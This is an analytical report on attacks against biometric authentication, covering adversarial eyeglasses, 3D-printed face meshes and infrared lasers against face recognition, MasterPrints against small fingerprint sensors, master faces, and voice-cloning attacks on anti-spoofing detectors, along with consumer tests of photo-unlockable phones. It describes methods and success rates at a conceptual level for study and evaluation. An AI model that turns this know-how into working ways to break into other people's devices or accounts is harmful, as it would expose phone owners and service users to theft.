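Sharif and colleagues chose eyeglass frames because people commonly wear them and they are easy to print. The frames covered about 6.5% of the picture. To make the pattern robust, the researchers optimised it over a set of photos of the wearer, shifting and rotating the frames slightly. They favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. They also favoured smooth patterns, because cameras do not reliably capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

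In the first tests, the frames were added to picture files. Impersonation succeeded in 91.67% of attempts against the network trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities, and in every attempt against two smaller networks trained to recognize 10 and 143 people.

For the physical test, three of the researchers wore printed frames and tried to pass as randomly chosen targets on the two smaller networks. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. The researchers took 30 to 50 photos in each session. The table gives the share of photos that the network assigned to the target, first when it picks the most likely person and then when its confidence must also exceed a threshold.

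| People known to the network | Wearer | Target | Assigned to the target | Also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | Woman, 40 | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | Man, 24 | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Man, 24, with larger frames | Man, 51 | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | Man, 62 | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | Man, 79 | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | Man, 43 | 100% | 100% |

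The networks had classified all the unaltered photos of the three researchers correctly, so the frames caused the errors. Impersonation could succeed despite differences in age and sex. Still, the photos in each row show one person wearing one pair of frames in one room, so the table amounts to six trials rather than a few hundred. In two of the six, the wearer never passed the threshold.

The networks also chose among a fixed list of people, whereas a phone performs one-to-one verification. A wearer therefore only had to resemble the target more than the nine or 142 others on the list. Sharif and colleagues added a threshold, but the larger network still accepted 0.4% of ordinary impostors. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), reported frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

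More recent work confirms that simulations can overstate how well physical attacks work. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested three face-paint patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photos. The patterns were less effective at preventing recognition than the simulation had suggested, although the simulation had mostly ranked the patterns and networks in the right order.

A physical attack must also pass the liveness check. According to Sharif and colleagues, such checks can largely stop printed photos and masks. Someone wearing patterned glasses has an advantage because he is alive and his face has depth. But the 2016 experiment included no liveness check. The researchers also designed the frames for colour photos, whereas Face ID uses infrared images and depth maps, so the results do not show that the frames would unlock an iPhone.

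Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe a later attack, AT3D, in which the attacker wears a 3D-printed mesh over part of the face. They report that it can evade both the matcher and the liveness check but requires specialised printing and a precise fit. Most researchers have tested their attacks under laboratory conditions. Wang and colleagues cite 26 such studies and only four that tested attacks on complete systems, including phones, in uncontrolled surroundings.

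## Do fingerprint and voice checks have the same weakness?

Fingerprint and voice matchers also accept any input that scores above a threshold, so an attacker can search for inputs that score well. For fingerprints, researchers have mostly looked for wolves, which are inputs that match many people's records, because the small sensors on phones make wolves easier to find. Applying the same idea to faces has led to an ongoing dispute. For voices, the usual attack is to copy one speaker's voice and then try to get the copy past a detector of synthetic speech.

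### Why small fingerprint sensors help the attacker

Many fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The software records where each point lies and which way the ridge runs there, then searches for a similar arrangement in the stored print. A small sensor captures only part of the finger, and partial prints from two people are more likely to look alike than full prints.

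The phone also cannot know which part of the finger its owner will put down next time. As Roy, Memon and Ross explain in *MasterPrint* (2017), phones therefore often store several partial prints of a finger at enrolment. A new print has to match only one of them, so every stored print adds a chance of a false match, as every record does in a one-to-many search. With k prints of each of n fingers, a stranger's chance of getting in becomes

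1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵏ

where p is his chance of matching any one stored print.

A MasterPrint is a real or artificial print that matches a large share of other people's. Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017), which quotes the paper's conclusions, gives an example at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. One MasterPrint matched only 1.4% of the partial prints in a test collection. But the collection held 12 prints of each finger, and for 10.6% of the people the MasterPrint matched at least one of the 12. If the 12 comparisons were independent, the figure would be 15.6%. It is lower because prints of the same finger resemble each other.

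According to *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?*, NYU Tandon's account of the study, random batches of 800 partial prints contained an average of 92 MasterPrints, or prints that matched at least 4% of the rest. A sample of 800 full prints contained only one. Memon compared a MasterPrint to the PIN 1234, which he said is correct about 4% of the time.

An attacker with five attempts would use five different MasterPrints, each chosen to match people the earlier ones missed. Memon reports in the lecture slides *Dictionary Attacks on Biometrics Systems* that five prints matched 26.46% of users in one collection and 65.20% in another, again at an FMR of 0.1%. The first collection had 12 prints per finger and the second about 80. Artificial MasterPrints also matched 2.8% of fingers when one full print was stored per finger, and 10.0% when eight were stored.

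Storing fewer prints makes the attack much less likely to succeed. In a later experiment, reported in *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) reduced the stored set from an average of 415 overlapping partial prints per finger to between four and seven carefully selected ones. The five-attempt attack then succeeded against 6% of fingers instead of 32%. Choosing the same number of prints at random reduced the success rate to 12%, so most of the improvement came from storing fewer prints. But a phone that stores fewer prints will reject its owner more often. Even with the carefully selected prints, the matcher rejected 23% of genuine attempts at an FMR of 0.1%, which few phone owners would tolerate.

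### DeepMasterPrints

The artificial MasterPrints of 2017 were lists of minutiae, not pictures, so nobody could have turned one directly into a false finger. *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017; presented at a conference in 2018) produced complete images. The researchers trained a network to draw fingerprints from lists of 100 numbers. An evolutionary search then tried many lists, counted how many people's fingers each picture matched, and concentrated on lists similar to the most successful ones. Unlike the gradient method for faces, this search needs only the matcher's decisions.

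The collection contained 720 fingers with 12 partial prints each. The researchers used half the fingers for the search and the other half for the test. The table shows the share of test fingers that a single artificial print matched. The second column gives a rough estimate, from the formula above, of how often a stranger's ordinary print would match a finger with 12 stored prints.

| FMR of one comparison | Ordinary print (estimate) | VeriFinger, used in the search | Bozorth3, not used | Innovatrics, not used |
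|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.11% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.50% | 2.78% | 3.61% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% |

At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the print matched about 19 times as many fingers as an ordinary print would be expected to match. On the two matchers that the search had not used, it matched two or three times as many at the same FMR. Bontrager and colleagues give a larger advantage, roughly tenfold for Innovatrics, but they seem to compare the result with the FMR of a single comparison, although an ordinary print also gets 12 chances. How well prints transferred to other matchers also varied widely. A print from a second network, trained on inked fingerprints, matched 23.06% of fingers on Bozorth3 at this FMR and 0.83% on Innovatrics.

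We can infer little about a good phone from the results in the bottom rows. Bontrager and colleagues considered an FMR of 0.01% an unlikely setting because it would inconvenience genuine users. But Temoshok and colleagues require a rate at least that strict for federal services, and Apple gives a figure of 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%, for Touch ID. Apple's figure covers a whole enrolled finger, so if the phone stores several prints of it, the rate for a single comparison must be lower still. In the strictest row of the table, the print matched four of 360 fingers.

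A strict threshold does not rule out these attacks, because attackers can improve their search. Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, returned to lists of minutiae and tried three better search methods. At an FMR of 0.01%, the best raised the success rate of five attempts from 4.72% to 17.50%.

All of these experiments compared files in software. To open a phone, an attacker would have to make an object with ridges that the sensor can read, without losing the details that fooled the matcher. Roy told NYU Tandon that the work took place in a simulated environment, and Memon added that a given manufacturer may not use minutiae.

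### Can one face match many people?

Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, applied the idea to faces. They searched the inputs of a network that generates realistic faces to find a face that a matcher would accept as many different people. Models that anyone can download were enough, and they found that the idea generalised "in some cases". Their follow-up, *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021), used several matchers and collections and simulated showing the faces to a camera.

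The largest claims come from Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022) at Tel Aviv University. In *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, they report that in some cases a single face matched more than 20% of the people in a standard photo collection. They set the thresholds at a false match rate of 0.1% or used the value the matcher's developers prescribed. Nine faces, each aimed at people the earlier ones had missed, together covered between 6% and 60% of the collection, depending on the matcher. They also made three-dimensional master faces that covered 40% to 50% of people on two matchers for depth data. But those tests used the threshold at which false matches and false non-matches are equally frequent, which is usually far too lenient for access control.

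*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested both groups' published images on six newer matchers and three larger collections. At an FMR of 0.1%, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, compared with the 17% to 22% the Tel Aviv group had reported. The faces' scores looked like those of ordinary strangers. The original researchers had used much of one of these collections to make the faces, but the faces did no better on it. This suggests that a master face exploits a fault in one particular matcher rather than something about the people in the collection.

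The two sets of results are compatible. As Terhörst and colleagues note, the earlier Tel Aviv paper never claimed that its faces would transfer to other matchers. It attacked the same older matchers that it had used in the search. The disagreement is about how much of a threat remains, which depends on whether an attacker can obtain the target's matcher and whether newer matchers have the fault at all.

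### How much room the embeddings have

Master faces exist only if people's embeddings are unevenly spread. Suppose that they were spread perfectly evenly over the sphere. Any input then matches the people within a fixed distance of it, and that region is equally large and equally populated wherever the input lies:

share of people matched by w = FMR, for every input w

If a matcher spread people evenly, the wolf attack probability would equal the false match rate (FMR), and no search could find an input that matched more people than an ordinary stranger does. When a matcher crowds many people into one region, an input in the middle of that region matches all of them. The Tel Aviv group's master faces were mainly very old or very young, perhaps because the older matchers were bad at telling people of those ages apart.

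Terhörst and colleagues compare the capacity N, the largest number of people whose embeddings fit on the sphere without any two matching, with M, the largest number of these people that one master face could match. In their illustration, M/N is 12.5% for embeddings of two numbers and 7.5% for embeddings of three. They calculated M and N for embeddings of three to ten numbers and extrapolated to longer ones. In their formulas, N grows exponentially with the length of the embedding and M grows only with its cube, so M/N becomes negligible for embeddings of 128 or 512 numbers.

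They advise readers to take only the rough magnitude from this extrapolation, which reaches far beyond ten. The argument also assumes that the matcher separates every two people perfectly, but real matchers confuse siblings and may leave much of the sphere unused. *On the Capacity of Face Representation* (2017) estimated how many people two real matchers, FaceNet and SphereFace, could tell apart while keeping false acceptances below a chosen rate. For photos taken in uncontrolled conditions, the estimate was about 100,000 people at a rate of 1% but only 70 at 0.001%. These estimates also rest on simplifying assumptions, but they cover two of the matchers that the early master faces had fooled. A long embedding therefore gives the developer room to separate people, but training may not use it.

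### Buying access to the matcher

For some years the evidence favoured the sceptics, but *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has reopened the question. It points out that many services rent their matcher from a company such as Amazon, and often say so publicly, so an attacker can rent the same one.

As in Kim and colleagues' attack on Amazon's service, the attacker uses the scores to work out where faces lie relative to each other, but not how the whole arrangement is rotated. If A is the table of embeddings, with one column per face, the scores make up the table S = AᵀA, and standard algebra recovers L = RA, where R is an unknown rotation. The rotation does not matter, because rotating the whole arrangement does not change how many people lie close to each point in it. He then chooses a set of points that together match as many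 people as possible in a public face collection, and reconstructs faces whose embeddings lie at those points. He needs no picture of the victim, and he learns from the target only whether it accepted.

With 5 to 30 attempts, the faces were accepted 2.03 to 8.17 times as often as those of ordinary strangers at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and 1.75 to 9.50 times as often at 1 in 100,000. The attack cost at most $100 in fees.

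Even with these multiples, the absolute risk to any one person is small. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, thirty ordinary attempts have at most a 0.03% chance of success, and the largest multiple raises that to less than 0.3%. An attacker who targeted 100,000 accounts could still break into nearly 300. The calculation leaves out liveness checks. In the system that Paik and colleagues attack, a user submits a picture and receives a yes or no. A service that also tests for a live person would be harder to enter.

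### Getting a false voice past two models

A speaker check first turns the recording into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. A network turns the spectrogram into an embedding, which the system compares with the one from the enrolment recording, much as with faces. In the slides already mentioned, Memon describes experiments on a network called VGGVox. At the threshold where it was equally likely to accept a stranger or reject the right speaker, both error rates were about 8%. He concluded that the speaker models of the time were unsuitable for security. His group also used gradients to make "master voices" that matched more people than ordinary recordings did. These worked on a different population of speakers, but the group had not yet tried playing them aloud to a real system.

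An attacker who has a recording of the victim can imitate the voice with speech software instead of using a master voice. A speaker check measures only how similar two voices are, so it can correctly give the imitation a high score, just as a face matcher can correctly recognise a photo. Services therefore add a detector for traces of synthesis or replay, the counterpart of a liveness check. The detector is usually a neural network as well, so the attacker can look for changes that hide these traces while keeping the voice close to the victim's.

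*Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes what it calls the first practical attack of this kind. The black-box attack is designed for smartphone app logins and telephone calls, and its altered speech also fooled human listeners. Kassis and Hengartner described another attack in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023). *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) summarises it as a black-box attack that uses ordinary signal processing, still works when played through the air, and defeats both the speaker check and the detector. The attack is less effective against detectors built on Wav2Vec2, a large speech network.

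The survey lists several other attacks. One alters only the silences and background noise, which some detectors rely on. Another trains a surrogate detector to mimic the target. A third uses a single filter that works on any recording and runs in real time, but only against the detector it was made for. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) again targets a speaker check and detector together. Given the variety of methods, the problem is unlikely to come from one badly designed detector. But the weaker results on Wav2Vec2 and the filter's dependence on its target mean that an attack that works against one detector may not work against another.

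### NIST's exclusion of voice

In guidelines NIST published in July 2025, Temoshok and colleagues write that voice-based biometric comparison "SHALL NOT be used". The guidelines do not bind private banks or apply to doors.

In its section on biometrics, NIST gives no reason specific to voice, such as voice cloning, for disallowing voice checks. Its general reasons for restricting biometrics also apply to faces and fingerprints, which it still allows. The sentence on voice appears among the rules on presentation attack detection, directly after the one that requires such detection for faces, which suggests but doesn't prove that spoofing was the concern.

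### The three traits compared

| | Fingerprint | Face | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs from the victim | Nothing for a MasterPrint; a copy of the print for a targeted attack | Nothing for a master face; a photo for a targeted attack | Nothing for a master voice; a recording for an imitation |
| What else he needs | A similar matcher to search on, and the device | The same matcher, perhaps rented | Speech software and a way past the detector |
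| What the sensor demands | An object with readable ridges | A face with depth, if the camera measures it; otherwise a picture may do | Sound, which any loudspeaker produces |
| What the experiments above tested | Files, on commercial matching software | Files, on research matchers and Amazon's rented one | Research models, and attacks designed for apps and telephone calls |

Fingerprint, voice and face checks differ more in their sensors than in their matchers. A fingerprint reader forces the attacker to make a physical object for each attempt, although the reader's small size also makes MasterPrints possible. A microphone hardly restricts the attacker, and on a telephone call the bank does not control the microphone. Face checks fall in between, and how much they restrict the attacker depends on whether the camera measures depth. Three-dimensional master faces show that one face can match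 many people even when the system uses depth data, but these faces existed only as files, and nobody in that study tried presenting one to a phone.

The face results come closest to a deployed product, because Paik and colleagues attacked the same matcher that real services rent. VeriFinger and Innovatrics are commercial fingerprint software, but none of the MasterPrint experiments included a phone's own sensor, threshold and liveness check.

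## What have tests on phones, door controllers and commercial services found?

Consumer organisations have tested several hundred phones by holding printed photos of the owners in front of them. Their results are the largest and most recent body of evidence on products people can buy. Tests with optimised inputs are much rarer, and those on complete products are several years old.

### Printed photos

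Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested 208 phones in its laboratory since October 2022, and 133 of them unlocked for a printed photo of the owner (Speight, *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*). The share that unlocked was 53% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. The Dutch consumer association got a similar result for phones that it had tested since June 2023 and that were still on sale in July 2026 (TechCentral.ie, *More and more phones with failing facial recognition*, 2026).

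Both organisations had found in earlier tests that photos fooled a smaller share of phones. Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* covers a 2019 Dutch test that used pictures from sources including social media and CCTV footage. Which?'s *Smartphones have face recognition that can be easily spoofed with 2D photo* gives the early results of the British tests.

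| Test | Phones tested | Opened to a photo | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch association, 2019 | 110 | 42 | 38% |
| Which?, first results from August 2022 | 48 | 19 | 40% |
| Which?, October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 | 64% |
| Dutch association, June 2023 to July 2026 | 133 | 92 | 69% |

The rise does not necessarily mean that manufacturers made their phones worse. Each organisation chose which models to test and counted each model once, however many people own it. A company that releases ten cheap handsets a year therefore affects the result ten times as much as one that releases a single popular phone. The figures are also a poor guide to the share of phone owners at risk, because the iPhone counts as only a few models.

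Still, a higher price or a newer model does not guarantee protection. The Dutch association's photos unlocked an Oppo phone (€1,300) and a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra (€1,250). OnePlus phones had resisted the photos in 2019, but by March 2026 Which? had listed six OnePlus models that a photo could unlock and said their owners had not received adequate warning.

In the Dutch test, Apple and Google were the only brands whose phones all resisted. Speight says that the Samsung Galaxy S26 series also passed, though the S25 series had failed, and that the more expensive "Pro" models of some brands, such as Honor, are much harder to trick.

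Differences in sensors explain much of this. Most Android phones take a flat colour picture with the ordinary front camera, and a good print can produce nearly the same picture as the owner's face. Face ID and Honor's Pro models also measure depth, which reveals that a sheet of paper lacks the contours of a face, however good the print is.

Manufacturers can stop printed photos without a depth camera, though most of those whose phones were tested have not done so. Google's Pixel 8, 9 and 10 also use a flat picture, but they passed. Speight attributes this to Google's machine learning and notes that these phones meet Android's strictest security class.

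A pass shows only that the laboratory's photo did not open the phone, and a more determined attacker might use something better. For example, according to The Next Web's *Researchers break iPhone's FaceID by putting modified glasses on unconscious people* (2019), researchers from the Chinese company Tencent unlocked an iPhone by putting altered glasses on its owner while he was unconscious. The face was real and was the owner's, so neither the depth camera nor the matcher had made a mistake. The glasses presumably defeated the check that the owner is awake and looking at the phone.

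### Inside one phone's liveness check

A phone that opens to a photo may still have a liveness check. In *Facial Recognition Research*, Gonzalez and Moles (2022) tested five Android phones for the security company IOActive: a Samsung Galaxy S10+, a OnePlus 7 Pro, a Nokia 9 PureView, a Xiaomi Mi 9 and a Vivo V15 Pro. All five relied on a single colour camera. In this part of the work, the testers knew nothing about the software. They used photos and three-dimensional masks of five people and usually made 20 attempts per person on each phone. Every phone opened to a photo or mask of at least one of the five people.

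The researchers then examined the OnePlus 7 Pro's software, which first checks that the picture shows a complete face of sufficient quality, with the eyes open. It then checks liveness by calculating a spoofing score before comparing the face with the owner's record. The phone unlocks if the face matches and the spoofing score is below a fixed limit. So the developers had anticipated the attack, but their check did not stop it for every subject.

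That limit involves the same trade-off as the matcher's threshold. Success in the IOActive tests also depended on whose photo the testers used. Gonzalez and Moles suggest that the cause could be an unbalanced set of training pictures or the way the camera handles different skin tones, but warn that five people are too few to establish a link with ethnicity. A manufacturer that tests with a handful of employees could easily miss such a difference.

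The testers made the attack easier by photographing cooperative subjects in lighting like that used for enrolment. A thief with a picture from social media would have more difficulty, although such pictures often worked in the Dutch test of 2019.

### The RealAI glasses

In the phones that unlocked for a photo of their owner, the matcher correctly recognised the owner's face. An adversarial example would instead make the matcher accept a pattern that isn't a copy of that face. News reports tend to describe both as "fooling face recognition".

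*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes a January 2021 demonstration by RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University. RealAI tried to unlock 20 phones with a pair of paper-covered glasses, using a printed pattern that an algorithm had calculated from a photo of the phones' supposed owner. All 19 Android phones opened within 15 minutes. They came from the five largest Chinese brands and included a flagship released the month before. The twentieth phone, an iPhone 11, stayed locked.

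The phones were ordinary products, so whatever liveness checks they had were presumably active. RealAI needed a photo of the victim, and nothing in the reports suggests that it had access to the phones' own matchers. According to BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*, a republished summary, the team enrolled the same face on all 20 phones, so the test covered only one victim.

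The RealAI glasses carried a printed eye region based on the victim's own eyes, whereas the frames that Sharif and colleagues tested in 2016 carried coloured patches in which no person would recognise the target. The RealAI wearer combined this partial copy of the victim with his own living skin, nose and mouth. The copied eyes could have produced the match while the rest of his face passed the liveness check. The calculated changes to the eyes may also have helped, or may have been unnecessary.

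Two further tests would have settled whether the phones accepted an adversarial pattern or just a partial copy of the victim's face. The first was to show each phone a plain photo of the victim. Several of the 19 would probably have opened, given the results of the consumer tests, and for those phones success with the glasses proves little. The second was to have the same wearer put on an unaltered print of the victim's eyes. If the phones had opened just as often, the optimisation would have contributed nothing. Neither account mentions either test. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a partial copy worn on a living face could open many Android phones of 2021, but weak evidence that those phones accepted a pattern that didn't copy the victim.

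The demonstration was also RealAI's own, and the company used it to recommend that face recognition apps add a module for detecting adversarial examples. This is a reason to want an independent repetition, though it doesn't make the result false. RealAI also claimed to have passed the face checks of some financial and government apps.

The iPhone's resistance is easier to understand, because a flat print designed for a colour camera looks quite different in Face ID's infrared image and depth map. But RealAI tested only one iPhone, with a pattern not designed for infrared light.

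### Printed meshes on four devices

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, replaced the flat print with AT3D, the 3D-printed mesh mentioned earlier, and reported their results in more detail. The mesh covers the wearer's eyes and nose and has the shape and colouring of part of a human face. They started from a photo of the victim, optimised the mesh's shape and colour together on a matcher they had, and then used the finished mesh in black-box attacks on commercial products.

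The study covered 50 pairs of attacker and victim, a large number for this kind of work. Of the seven earlier physical attacks that Yang and colleagues list for comparison, none had more than 30 physical tests, and only one had been tested against a commercial liveness check. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) tested that attack with five volunteers wearing 3D-printed glasses, and found that the glasses passed a commercial liveness service fairly consistently because they hardly change the depth of the face.

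The new tests included two phones with colour and depth cameras, and two access control units with colour, depth and infrared cameras. Liveness checks were active on all four. The paper omits the manufacturers' names and labels the devices only by number, without identifying which are the phones. The last column below, calculated from the counts, gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

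| Device | Pairs tested | Accepted as the victim | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 23 | 32% to 61% |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 35% to 93% |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |

The table shows that the attack worked on all four devices, at rates thousands of times higher than any false match rate (FMR) a manufacturer would advertise. Even the lowest plausible rate for device 4, about 7%, would be alarming for a door. The intervals are too wide to establish whether device 4 was safer than device 3.

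Device 1 also reported its similarity scores, so Yang and colleagues could assess the matcher and the liveness check separately. The matcher accepted 33 of the 50 wearers. The liveness check then rejected ten of these (30%) and let the other 23 through.

Separate tests on commercial online services had similar results. On three face comparison services, from Amazon, Tencent and the Chinese company Face++, the average similarity between attacker and victim rose from 8–24 to 75–84 on a 100-point scale. Four liveness services, which judge a picture without asking the user to do anything, passed between 41 and 48 of the 50 wearers. Yang and colleagues did not focus on services that tell the user to turn their head or blink, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

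All four devices had depth cameras. Depth sensing stops a printed photo but not somebody who brings an object of the right shape. The piece lay on a real face and stayed close to one in depth, colour and infrared appearance. This result does not show that the piece would open an iPhone, since the paper lists no infrared camera for either of the two phones it tested.

### How much of the mesh is a copy?

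The meshes are not pure patterns either. Yang and colleagues obtained the best results when the optimisation began with the shape and colouring of the victim's own face, fitted to the attacker's pose. They measured how much this mattered in a simulation with picture files, using one of the commercial comparison services as the target:

| Starting point of the optimisation | Accepted by the commercial service |
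|---|---|
| Random shape and colouring | 45.25% |
| The attacker's own face | 41.50% |
| The victim's face, in the attacker's pose | 84.75% |

Starting the mesh from the victim's face roughly doubled the success rate, so copying clearly helped. But more than 40% of attempts succeeded when the mesh started as part of the attacker's own face, which means that optimisation can often cause errors in the matcher itself without a copy to start from.

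This comparison still leaves some doubt. The method builds every mesh from a statistical model of human faces, which restricts the result to plausible facial shapes and colours, so a mesh that began as the attacker's nose may have gradually acquired features of the victim's. The table also lacks results for the most useful test, an unoptimised piece of the victim's face. If that alone had been accepted 80% of the time, optimisation would have added little to the best result.

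The physical tests used the third method, so nobody can tell how many of the 23 acceptances on device 1 came from copying and how many from optimisation. The difference is unimportant to the device's owner but matters a great deal to the developer, because the remedy for copying is a liveness check that detects pieces of false skin, while the remedy for optimisation is a matcher that is harder to mislead.

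The study also does not independently confirm the RealAI demonstration, because RealAI is among the authors' affiliations and two of them were interns there during the work.

### Glasses with an infrared laser

In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Kansas tested an attack that uses a small laser built into a pair of glasses and pointed at the camera. People cannot see the laser's infrared light, but many ordinary cameras record it as a bright spot with rings around it. The light changes the picture of the attacker's face and therefore its embedding. The light contains no features of the victim, so if the system accepts the attacker, the matcher has made an error.

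In a laboratory, fifteen people acted as attackers against open-source face matchers and a database of 1,000 people. The recognition pipeline consisted of face detection, embedding and comparison, with no liveness stage. In the white-box version, the attacker knew the matcher, the camera and everyone in the database.

For one combination of face detector and matcher, all 15 attackers managed to pass as somebody in the database. Impersonating a chosen person was much harder. When Wang and colleagues picked five targets at random and had every attacker try 190 laser settings, the numbers of successes were:

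0, 22, 17, 6 and 0, out of 15 × 190 = 2,850 tries for each target

The attack succeeded in 45 of 14,250 tries, or about 0.3%. No attacker could impersonate two of the five targets. Wang and colleagues explain that the attackers' faces were too far from those targets' faces in the embedding space for the laser to produce a match.

The researchers improved the odds by first simulating the attack to select suitable pairs of attacker and target and a narrow range of laser settings. With this preparation, they report success rates of, for example, 80% within about eight seconds. These rates are for favourable pairs that the attacker picked with full knowledge of the system, so they do not measure the chance that a given thief gets into a given phone.

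The attack is better suited to a door that opens to a face alone, because the attacker can match any of the 1,000 records. Varying the laser gives the attacker more chances, since each setting produces a slightly different face. The result with the 15 attackers shows how these chances add up, although a matcher with a much stricter threshold would presumably have admitted fewer of them. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack worked on commercial models they knew less about. Their main laboratory tests do not show whether a real access control unit would have detected a laser shining into its camera.

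### Work from 2025 and 2026

No repetition of the RealAI or mesh tests on current phones appears to have been published. Researchers have continued to develop physical attacks, but mostly on other targets or with other aims:

- *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch that works in front of a camera and also deceives a second matcher that its makers had not used to design it.
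- Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, study attackers who impersonate somebody with projected light. Most of them work for a Chinese consumer finance company, which suggests that at least one lender takes physical attacks seriously.
- *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports a pattern shown on a phone's screen that works against commercial comparison services and a real commercial camera. It lets people avoid recognition but does not impersonate anybody, so it would not open a door that admits only enrolled people.
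- *Ghost Attack* (2026), from October, uses a reflection placed between the face and the camera. It claims to deceive matchers and liveness checks at the same time, without any access to the models. The physical tests of recognition used five open-source models.

The last of these comes closest to the earlier tests because it addresses the liveness check as well as the matcher, but it does not show what would happen on a finished product, which has its own camera, threshold and limit on attempts. *From Pixels to Reality* notes that evaluations of physical attacks rarely include closed commercial camera systems, even though buildings and workplaces depend on them. The public evidence on door controllers therefore comes largely from the two anonymous units in the mesh study.

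Attacks will probably also work less well on complete systems. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) notes that attacks that target only the matcher become less practical when a liveness model checks the same picture, because the liveness model catches many of them. But the RealAI team and Yang's group got past complete systems, and attackers' methods have improved since. Those tests are too old to show how secure current products are. Manufacturers may have fixed the weaknesses, as Samsung seems to have done for photos with the S26, or they may never have looked for them.

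### What the thief gets

Nearly all of these phone tests concern the lock screen, and a printed photo that unlocks a phone does not necessarily give access to the owner's bank account. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* quotes Fairphone, a manufacturer whose phone failed, as saying that Android blocks face checks in its weakest security class from payments and banking apps. Motorola adds that its phones require a PIN, password or pattern after a restart or more than four hours of inactivity.

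According to Speight, the thief can still see private messages, the photo gallery (which may contain pictures of documents) and the payment history with the last four digits of bank cards. The thief can also send and receive the owner's email, which many online services use to reset forgotten passwords. The restriction on payments therefore leaves the thief some indirect ways to get the owner's money.

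Manufacturers and consumer organisations disagree about whether this is a defect. Motorola and Honor describe the flat-picture systems as a convenience. OnePlus points out that before turning the feature on, every user must read a notice that it is less secure than a fingerprint or a PIN. Which? partly accepts this defence. It still recommends some phones that a photo can unlock if they display a clear warning during setup, and it credits Xiaomi with including one on 26 models. By its count, Motorola and OnePlus together released 27 vulnerable models without an adequate warning.

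The Dutch association rejects the defence. Its director, Sandra Molenaar, told TechCentral.ie that phones should have good face recognition or none. She has a point about security, because the phone already has a PIN and a weak face check adds a second way to unlock it. Warning the owner about that risk does not stop a thief who has the owner's photo.

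## Which attacks do criminals use?

Unlocking a phone with a printed photo requires no knowledge of machine learning, and neither do the known frauds against banks' identity checks. Criminals commit these frauds with stolen pictures, face-swapping software, and prepared video that replaces the camera's picture. No public case appears to show a criminal optimising an input against a face, fingerprint or voice matcher. Critics therefore object that much research on adversarial examples deals with a threat that hardly occurs in practice.

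### The cheapest way in

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made an early version of this objection in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They looked at papers that defend models against small changes to a picture, and asked whether anyone with a real goal would attack by making such changes. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes less effort than calculating a subtle pattern and works in any light.

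Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to the patterned glasses of Sharif and colleagues, because the disguise also fools the guard. If there is no guard, the attacker has no reason to be subtle. A thief with a stolen phone, for example, can show its camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no real system where an attacker would need to use a change that people couldn't see.

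Their criticism applies to invisible changes in image files, but not to the printed meshes that opened access control units. This is because they count any input designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, and they include the stolen phone among the realistic cases worth studying.

The paper also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs and hopes for an error. In access control, this attacker is called a zero-effort impostor. If a defence against small changes to inputs raises the ordinary error rate, it makes this attack more likely to succeed. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

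In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

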